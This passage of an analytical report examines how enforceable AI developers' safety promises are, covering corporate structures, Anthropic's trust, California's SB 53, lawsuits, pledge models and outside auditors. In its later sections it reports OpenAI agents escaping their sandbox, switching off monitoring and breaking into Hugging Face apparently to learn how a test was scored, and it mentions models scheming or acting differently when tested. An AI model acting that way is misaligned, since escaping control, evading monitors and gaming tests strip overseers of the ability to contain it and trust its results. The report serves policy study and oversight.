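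The verdict is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but it shows a problem with enforcing such promises. A company can move away from its original purpose in small steps over many years, and a donor who waits to see where it is going may lose the right to sue. If the same three-year limit applied to the end of the profit cap, a private challenger would have to sue by about October 2028, probably before anyone knew how much the cap would have been worth. Few others could have brought the case. Musk had standing to argue because he was a donor, but he also owned a competing AI company, so OpenAI could easily question his motives.

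### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The law mainly permits directors to give up some profit for the public's sake. If they delay a profitable model for that reason, shareholders will find it hard to win a lawsuit over the lost money.

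It gives the public much less. The company has to report to its shareholders on its public purpose only every other year, and it may keep the report private, as HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* notes. Only shareholders can sue over how the company balances profit against that purpose, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2m worth if that is less. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.3 trillion, 2% would be about $26bn, so the company's stock-market listing in November 2026 made such a suit possible for many more people.

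Shareholders who sue would have to prove that the directors struck the wrong balance between profit and public benefit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and almost any serious decision could fit that description. Jill Fisch, a law professor quoted by HeadTopics, said that what counts as socially responsible AI is "really contestable". Shareholders can also vote to give up public benefit status. Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation and later stopped being one.

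### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees, to this structure. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangement to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds special Class T shares, which let it appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit points out in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace the directors who could.

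The trust has control over decisions, but its Class T shares carry no right to profits. Separately, Anthropic has set up a public benefit fund and will commit more shares to it as the company grows. Its seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. NPR puts each founder's stake at over $20bn, so the pledges together are worth at least $112bn, not far below the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake when the foundation received it. But the pledges are personal, and unless the founders have already transferred the shares, probably nobody could enforce them.

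Outsiders have questioned the trust's power from early on. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this rule and to the limits on who can enforce the trust. Only the company and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can do so, which means the public cannot go to court to defend it.

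Under Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, ending the trust requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this route to neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether a model was safe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

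The trust has some protection because ending it requires all seven founders to agree. If each had an 80% chance of agreeing and they decided independently, the chance that all seven would agree would be 21%. But they probably would not decide independently, because they left OpenAI together, have run Anthropic together for more than five years and would all face the same commercial pressure.

### What the stock-market listing changed

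Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3bn. New investors gained little formal power. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not appoint. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, told HeadTopics that this leaves "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism". It would also make it hard for an investor to push Anthropic to abandon its mission for profit.

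The listing affects the company more through its share price. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232bn, or about $44m each on average, though some hold far more than others. If a safety delay cut the price by 5%, employees would lose an average of $2.2m each. The founders would need their support to overrule the trust, and employees can now check every day how much caution costs them. Before the listing, they had only occasional valuations and fewer chances to sell.

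Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. The money from the sale may make such delays easier to afford. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the value of their shares, so they will find it harder to complain that they were misled if there is a delay.

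The listing did give outsiders more information. The terms on which founders and shareholders can end the trust are now in a public filing, with legal penalties for misstatements. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports from the same filing that after most of the founders leave and their special share lapses, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups that serve three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The trust would then matter more, because the founders could no longer outvote other shareholders. In the meantime, the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

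### Which structures have stopped a decision

The table sets out who can enforce and change each structure, and whether it is publicly known to have stopped something the company wanted.

| Structure | Who can enforce it | Who can change or end it | Has it stopped a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | The nonprofit | The nonprofit and investors, if regulators did not object | No known case |
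| The OpenAI Foundation's control | The attorneys general | The foundation's board, after notice to them | Only briefly, in 2023 |
| California's agreement with OpenAI | The state's attorney general | He and OpenAI together | Not the agreement itself, but the review behind it did |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough holding | A shareholder vote, and at OpenAI the foundation too | No known case |
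| Anthropic's trust | The company and long-standing stockholders | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | No known case |

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A partial exception came in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Microsoft then offered to hire the staff, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board could legally have refused to reinstate him, but the staff and Microsoft could have left it in control of a company with almost no employees.

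The foundation's safety committee has had opportunities to act since then. OpenAI presented its 2026 pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as company decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee demanded them or only agreed to them. Anthropic's trust is equally hard to assess. The company has to consult it on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but still dropped the general promise to pause. The trustees may have agreed to the change or objected and been overruled.

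An oversight body that never blocks anything could still have influence, because executives may drop plans they expect it to reject. But outsiders would see the same record if it had no influence. Anthropic could help them tell the difference by publishing the trust's advice on each major change, and OpenAI could help by reporting how often its committee had asked for a delay.

The attorneys general did stop OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control. Unlike the board in 2023, they did not depend on OpenAI's staff or investors, and OpenAI could not avoid them by moving its employees to another company. They protected the nonprofit's control better than its share of the profits, because they let OpenAI drop the profit cap. Both states elect their attorneys general, and a successor may care less about OpenAI or want to keep its jobs in the state.

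For now, California at least is willing to take OpenAI to court. In November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack under consumer-protection and nuisance law. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also named the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to supervise the company, as a defendant.

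## Law: when breaking a published promise carries a penalty

The law can increase L, the loss a developer suffers when outsiders catch it breaking a promise, by adding fines, damages and court orders to the loss of trust. Most of the laws that could do this predate the AI companies and punish deception or carelessness rather than broken promises as such. More recently, several legislatures have passed laws requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

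### Four routes through older law

| Route in US law | What the claimant must prove | Who may sue | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices (section 5 of the FTC Act) | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC); state attorneys general under similar state laws | An order to stop, with federal fines mainly for breaking an earlier order; many states can fine at once |
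| Securities fraud | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, made knowingly or recklessly, and a loss that followed from it | The Securities and Exchange Commission; investors who traded the shares | Damages and fines |
| Contract, or reliance on a promise | A definite promise, and either an agreement or a loss from reasonably relying on the promise | The person who received the promise | Compensation, and occasionally an order to perform |
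| Negligence | A failure to take reasonable care, which caused harm | The people harmed | Compensation |

Section 5 works best against assurances. The FTC does not have to show that a company meant to deceive, so a developer that advertises that it monitors all its models but monitors only half cannot defend itself by showing that its staff believed the claim. A promise is harder to challenge, because a developer that meant to keep it has not misled anyone by making it. But if the developer stops keeping the promise but leaves it on its website, it may be misleading customers about what it does now.

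The FTC has also acted against a company that changed a promise. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning of promising not to rent out customers' personal information, then changing its privacy policy and renting out information it had already collected. By analogy, an AI developer could probably drop a promise for future customers, but not always for those who had already given it something in return. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, an amount that would not deter a company with billions of dollars at stake.

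Later breaches can cost much more. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5bn for violating that settlement. In the running example, a $5bn deposit with a trustee was just enough to make the developer keep its promise, and a fine of that size would have the same effect. But the FTC can usually seek such a fine only from a company it has already caught breaking a promise.

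Under securities law, a company can owe similar sums for a first violation. Investors who sue over a false statement in a prospectus do not have to show that the company knew it was false. If a false claim in Anthropic's prospectus about its safeguards led the shares to fall 5% below their offer price, people who had bought the $81.3bn of shares on sale could claim about $4bn, twice the $2bn gain in the running example. But investors can recover money only if the price falls, and a company that quietly skips a costly delay may see its price rise. The damages would also go to investors, not to the people an unsafe model had harmed.

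A customer whose contract includes a safety promise can sue if the developer breaks it, but most published promises are not part of such a contract. People without such a contract can sometimes recover what they lost by relying on a promise. For example, a hospital that spent $1m installing a model because the developer had promised to support it for five years might recover the $1m. Hardly anyone could show a similar loss from relying on a promise to pause training.

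A company can be liable for negligence without having made a promise, but promises common in its industry can influence what judges and juries consider reasonable care. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper* responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tug had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court said an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable.

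Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer that set none would have more trouble arguing that nobody expects developers to set them. But as more developers weaken or abandon their promises to pause, never pausing looks more normal, although a court could still find the whole industry careless. Victims would also have to prove that skipping the precaution caused their injury, which may be impossible if only the company has the records.

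### Why vague wording escapes

US courts treat some statements as "puffery", meaning praise or aspiration so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. In 2017 an appeals court rejected a fraud claim by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's published code of ethics. The judges considered the code aspirational, so the investors could not prove it false.

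Lawsuits over many AI promises would probably fail too. OpenAI's promise to spread AI's benefits widely includes no figure that a judge could compare with what happened. Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" is hard to disprove unless someone inside the company can testify that nobody considered it. Promising to finish a specific test before a specific release is much riskier for a company, because a single document can show that it broke the promise.

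Phrasing a claim as an opinion does not always protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a share-offering document can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. A developer that wrote "we believe our model is safe" in such a document without having tested the model could therefore be liable even if its executives sincerely believed it.

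In the classic English case, an advertisement did bind a company. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show that it was sincere. When Louisa Carlill caught influenza and claimed the money, the company called its offer mere puff. The Court of Appeal ruled for her in 1892. The deposit helped persuade the judges that the company meant its promise.

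### Laws that require developers to follow their frameworks

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in damage. Developers must also report their risk assessments when they release a model, including any role outside evaluators played, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about them. Developers that already disclose this information in system cards would count as meeting the reporting duty, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so for them the law mainly adds a penalty rather than new disclosures.

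New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The amended act uses the same revenue threshold as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits, which could raise p as well as L.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whether or not they have promised to. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. Developers that sign the code must write a safety framework and define in advance which levels of risk they will accept. Signing makes it easier to show compliance with the Act, but a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act.

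| Law | When it applies | Which developers have the main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | Those with annual revenue above $500m that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Those above the same revenue threshold | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Those whose models pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |

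A $1m fine is 0.05% of the $2bn gain in the running example. Even if the broken promise were certain to be discovered, a court would have to find 2,000 separate violations before the fines cancelled the gain, and a developer would argue that one release is one violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the original bill would have allowed fines of up to $10m, or 0.5% of the gain. New York also cut its maximum fines by 90%.

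European fines can be much larger. A developer with $50bn in revenue could owe up to $1.5bn. Adding that to the example's L of $5bn would lower the chance of discovery needed for the developer to keep the promise from 40% to about 31%. The maximum fine also rises with revenue, so it would not become trivial as the developer grew, as a fixed sum could.

SB 53 may influence companies even though its fines are small. Executives who would drop a voluntary promise may be more reluctant to break the law, which raises m. A proven violation would also be embarrassing and could help other people sue. And because the law also applies to a developer's large competitors, the developer falls less far behind them by keeping its promises.

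Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wanted the law to go further. One expert told Fortune that OpenAI might be sincerely trying to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors.

The law has a larger gap in what companies must report. Developers have to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but legislators narrowed the definition so that several kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because it caused none of the injuries or catastrophic harm the law covers and happened during a safety evaluation. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the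 risks from models they use internally, so officials may know more than the public, but they may still not learn of every escape.

SB 53 also does not stop a developer from weakening its framework. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, a company must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, so the public may learn of the change after it has taken effect. A developer that wants to drop a promise has a good reason to amend it first, since following the amended version is lawful.

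### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

The law's first public test came five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

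OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked this autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests and expert judgement.

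Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original text was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's staff may always have intended this reading, but the duty to follow a framework is weak if the developer can decide what it means at the time of release. Courts often interpret unclear wording in a contract against the company that drafted it. They might hesitate to treat a framework the same way when the result is a fine, since people are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids. SB 53's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements might not protect OpenAI either, because it covers a developer that misdescribes its compliance, and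 the Midas Project's main complaint was that OpenAI had not complied.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release is publicly known. Only he can sue for the fines, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to decide who was right.

### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

The largest cases so far use the older laws. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. He cites OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, but alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and learned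 of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes these as incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks. Bonta says that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A judge could order it to hand over more, so the lawsuit may make outsiders more likely to discover a breach even if California loses.

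An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, penalties would reach $2bn only after 400,000 violations, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts them. Ten misleading posts would bring $50,000 in penalties if each post is one violation, but the total could be enormous if each misled customer is one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 misleading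 communications about medical implants.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. For a developer deciding whether to break a promise, that threat adds g to L. In the running example, L would rise from $5bn to $7bn, and the developer would keep its promise if outsiders had at least a 29% chance of finding out, down from 40%. A court would first have to work out how much of the profit came from the breach.

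The FTC is also investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for possible unfair or deceptive acts. An official confirmed the broad inquiry on 30 September 2026, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. It has not announced a finding or penalty against either company in this inquiry.

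At least eight other states are suing OpenAI, but those lawsuits mainly allege that ChatGPT harmed its users. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. If that succeeded, it could change executives' decisions more than a company fine would, since shareholders bear that cost.

Enforcement depends on who holds office as well as on the law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a member of the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it. Executives who think officials will settle for a warning will expect to lose less than the maximum fine.

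### The White House accord

The FTC confirmed its inquiry one day after six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The accord imposes no fines and gives nobody a right to sue. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that its commitments were voluntary and that it "sets forth expectations". A company that skips the audits and says so openly therefore risks only its reputation and the president's displeasure.

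A company that skips outside audits but tells customers that an auditor has checked its controls has made a false factual claim, which the FTC or a state could challenge as deceptive. Older law can therefore give a voluntary promise some force, but only if the company misleads people about it.

### A model of voluntary pledges with penalties

Penalties can also be part of the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI race in which developers choose whether to make a safety pledge and face punishment if they break it.

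In the model, two developers race for a prize of 10,000. A careful developer pays 1 per round for precautions, moves at speed 1 and needs about 100 rounds to finish. A careless one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but if it wins, it loses everything with probability r. The two share the prize if they finish at the same time.

Ignoring the smaller costs and benefits, two careful developers each earn 50 per round. At r = 0.5, two careless developers each earn 37.5. But a careless developer racing a careful one earns 75, and its rival earns nothing. Each developer is therefore tempted to cut corners, although both would earn more if neither did.

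This conflict arises when r is between about 33% and 78%. At lower risks the two developers do best together by being careless, and at higher risks neither gains by being careless. Han and colleagues let a population of 100 developers copy whichever of five strategies earned more.

| Strategy | Makes the pledge? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Careful if both developers pledged, careless otherwise; never punishes |
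| AS-out | No | Always careful |
| AU-in | Yes | Always careless, so it breaks its pledge |
| AU-out | No | Always careless |
| PS | Yes | Like AS-in, but punishes a rival that breaks its pledge |

Punishment cuts the speed of a developer that breaks its pledge from 1.5 to 0.5, so that developer falls behind a careful rival. The developer that imposes the punishment also slows down, by 0.3 in one version and 1 in another.

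When Han and colleagues applied the punishment to every careless developer, whether or not it had pledged, the results depended on how much punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff. If the reduction was small, developers were careful even at low risks, where carelessness would have earned them more. If it was large, many remained careless in the range where they would all have gained from care. Voluntary pledges did better in both respects. With pledges, openly careless developers (AU-out) dominated at low risks. As the risk rose, developers that pledged and punished cheats (PS) took over, followed by those that were always careful without a pledge (AS-out). Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, but halving the penalty made developers less careful in the conflict range.

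Pledges work in the model partly because a developer gains little by refusing to make one. AS-in and PS developers are careful only when their rival has also pledged, so a developer that refuses has to race a careless rival. However, developers that broke their pledges survived in some runs where punishment was expensive.

The model's main weakness is that it leaves out harm to people outside the race. After a disaster, the careless developer loses its winnings, but no outsider is hurt. When Han and colleagues call carelessness at low risk socially beneficial, they therefore ignore the people who would suffer most from a dangerous AI system. A 20% chance of disaster might be a good bet for two companies but a terrible one for everyone else. The model also has a developer's rival or the institution able to tell when it has broken its pledge, while outsiders usually cannot tell this about AI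 companies. Finally, the penalty in the model removes two thirds of the cheat's speed, whereas a $1m fine would hardly slow a large developer.

### What happened when US factories pledged to police themselves

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined whether US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act improved their compliance after promising the Environmental Protection Agency to look for and report their own violations. Their data covered 1993 to 2003 and included facilities that had not made this promise.

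Facilities were more likely to keep their pledges when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had pledged under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

The finding about threats can be reconciled with Han and colleagues' finding that punishment makes pledges work, because a standing penalty for breaking a pledge is different from a threat that pushes a company into making one. A company that pledges to escape a regulator's threat has already received most of the benefit when the threat goes away. This is a reason to doubt promises that AI developers made in the months after the Hugging Face attack, while they were under investigation.

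This comparison, like the one with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, is imperfect because Clean Air Act inspectors enforce legal limits, whereas AI developers mostly set their own. If the factories' pledges worked because of close surveillance, heavier fines alone may do little to make AI developers' pledges work.

### Does liability make companies promise less?

A company can avoid the penalty for breaking a promise by not making the promise. Lawyers who see a public safety plan as evidence for a future lawsuit will advise their clients to say less and to replace "will" with "may". The public could be left with promises that carry little legal risk because they commit the company to nothing.

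There is good evidence that liability affects what companies say. In 1995 the US Congress gave listed companies more protection from lawsuits over their forecasts. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, found that companies, especially those most at risk of being sued, published more earnings and sales forecasts afterwards. In June 2024 Canada passed a law requiring companies to be able to substantiate their environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, blamed uncertainty about the law and removed almost everything from its website, and outsiders could not tell how much of the deleted material was true.

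The evidence from AI is weaker. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the objection, but it gave other reasons. Google DeepMind had hedged its safeguards seven months before SB 53 became law, so vague promises have other causes too.

Bonta's lawsuit may discourage disclosure more directly. As evidence against OpenAI, he cites the company's own reports that its agents could switch off monitoring and its long history of warning about AI-powered attacks. He would have had less evidence of this kind against a company that had never looked for such failures. Less disclosure would hurt outsiders, who depend heavily on what developers admit. Courts and regulators could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

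Outsiders can be better off with fewer promises if liability makes those promises more reliable. Suppose that without liability a developer makes ten promises and keeps five, and nobody can tell which five. If liability leads it to make only six but keep them all, outsiders get one more kept promise and can plan around all six. If it makes only three, outsiders can rely on all three but get two fewer kept promises than they would without liability.

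Legislators can limit companies' retreat into silence or vague promises by not leaving the choice to them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they cannot stay silent, but they can publish one that commits them to less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The EU goes further by imposing duties that apply whatever a company has promised. Developers there have less to gain from vague wording, but regulators have to decide what counts as adequate safety in a field that the companies know much better than they do.

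## Outside verification: auditors, embedded evaluators, whistleblowers and technical proof

A court can punish a developer for breaking a promise only if someone can establish what the developer did, and the developer usually holds the evidence. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to give outsiders more of that evidence. They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. Passengers trust an aircraft because of the inspections, laws and institutions behind it, and the group, several of whom worked at OpenAI, wanted AI developers to earn trust in the same way.

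### Turning a promise into a verifiable claim

OpenAI's promise of "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage" is hard to verify because it does not specify who reviews the model or what they must examine. A hypothetical version would be easier to check: "No employee outside the research team will use a new frontier model until two reviewers who did not help build it have signed a report on every test in our safety framework."

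| Part of the claim | Evidence | Access an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| It covers every new frontier model | A list of training runs that matches the records of computing use | Both sets of records |
| Two reviewers did not help build the model | The signed report and staff records | The report, and interviews with the reviewers |
| They reported on every test | The raw results, and a repeat of some tests | The model, and enough computing power to test it |
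| Nobody else used the model first | Logs of who used it and when | The logs, and a way to confirm that nobody has edited them |

A single log entry dated before the report would show that OpenAI had broken this promise. But OpenAI could keep it by signing a report full of failed tests and releasing the model anyway. A developer can make many verifiable promises about things that hardly matter, so outsiders also have to ask whether keeping a promise would protect anyone.

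### How much a passed check tells the public

Suppose half of all developers are careful, as in the earlier example, and an outside check passes 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones. The chance that a developer that passes is careful is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

which is above the 0.7 that the public needs before it trusts a developer. If a lenient checker passes 60% of careless developers, the chance reaches only 0.6 and the public still withholds its trust. The check is useful to the public only if it passes fewer than about 39% of careless developers.

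A strict auditor is less useful if a developer can try several and publish only a pass. A careless developer that hires up to three strict auditors in turn has a 49% chance of passing at least once. If careful developers do the same, the chance that a developer is careful rises to only 67% when it publishes a pass.

An honest checker can also be lenient because its tests are weak. Some tests look for scheming, in which an AI model secretly works against its developer's intentions. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* Researchers who design such tests reply that the tests are meant to show what a model can do under pressure, not to predict its everyday behaviour. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make a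 good result weak evidence no matter who ran the test.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors lenient comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose over a false report, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

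For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
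| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Even if the auditors passed every plant that complied, only 44% of the plants that passed were complying, compared with 41% of all plants.

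Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. They had good reason to, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity and kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

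Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and skip the work. And if auditors were not assigned at random, a reputation for leniency would still help them get hired by plants.

They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. A second team can measure the same chimney a week or two later, but nobody can measure as directly whether a model would deceive its developer. AI auditors therefore have more room for judgement, which probably makes their independence more important.

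### Auditors that the developer chooses

AI developers generally choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. A hired auditor is most useful for answering a fixed question about records, such as whether a company ran the tests listed in its framework. The White House accord and some of the new statutes call for outside audits, but a developer that can replace its auditor still has some control over what the audit finds.

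In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as the first outside evaluator to work inside Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Faculty may do honest work, but a harsh report could cost Accenture business with Anthropic worth much more than the audit fee.

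METR, a nonprofit, avoids part of this conflict by not taking payment from the developers it assesses. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71m in commitments over six months. It still depends on developers for access and for many of the facts. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked the company to confirm assumptions the report's argument relied on, but could not publish the answers. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. An invited reviewer can therefore confirm that a public report matches the private one, but will find it harder to confirm that the private report is complete.

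Developers could pay into a common pool, in proportion to their revenue, and let a body they do not control assign evaluators at random. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests. Few organisations can do this work, so random assignment would make little difference at first. Repeat tests and central payment would help even with only three or four evaluators. Someone would also have to act on bad results, as Gujarat's regulator did.

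### The outside report on the Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can learn when the company under investigation sets the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

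Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

The public still learned something from the investigators that it would not have learned from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's account, as relayed by The Decoder, was that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. When the investigators noted gaps in an early private report, OpenAI responded by giving them a fuller set of records.

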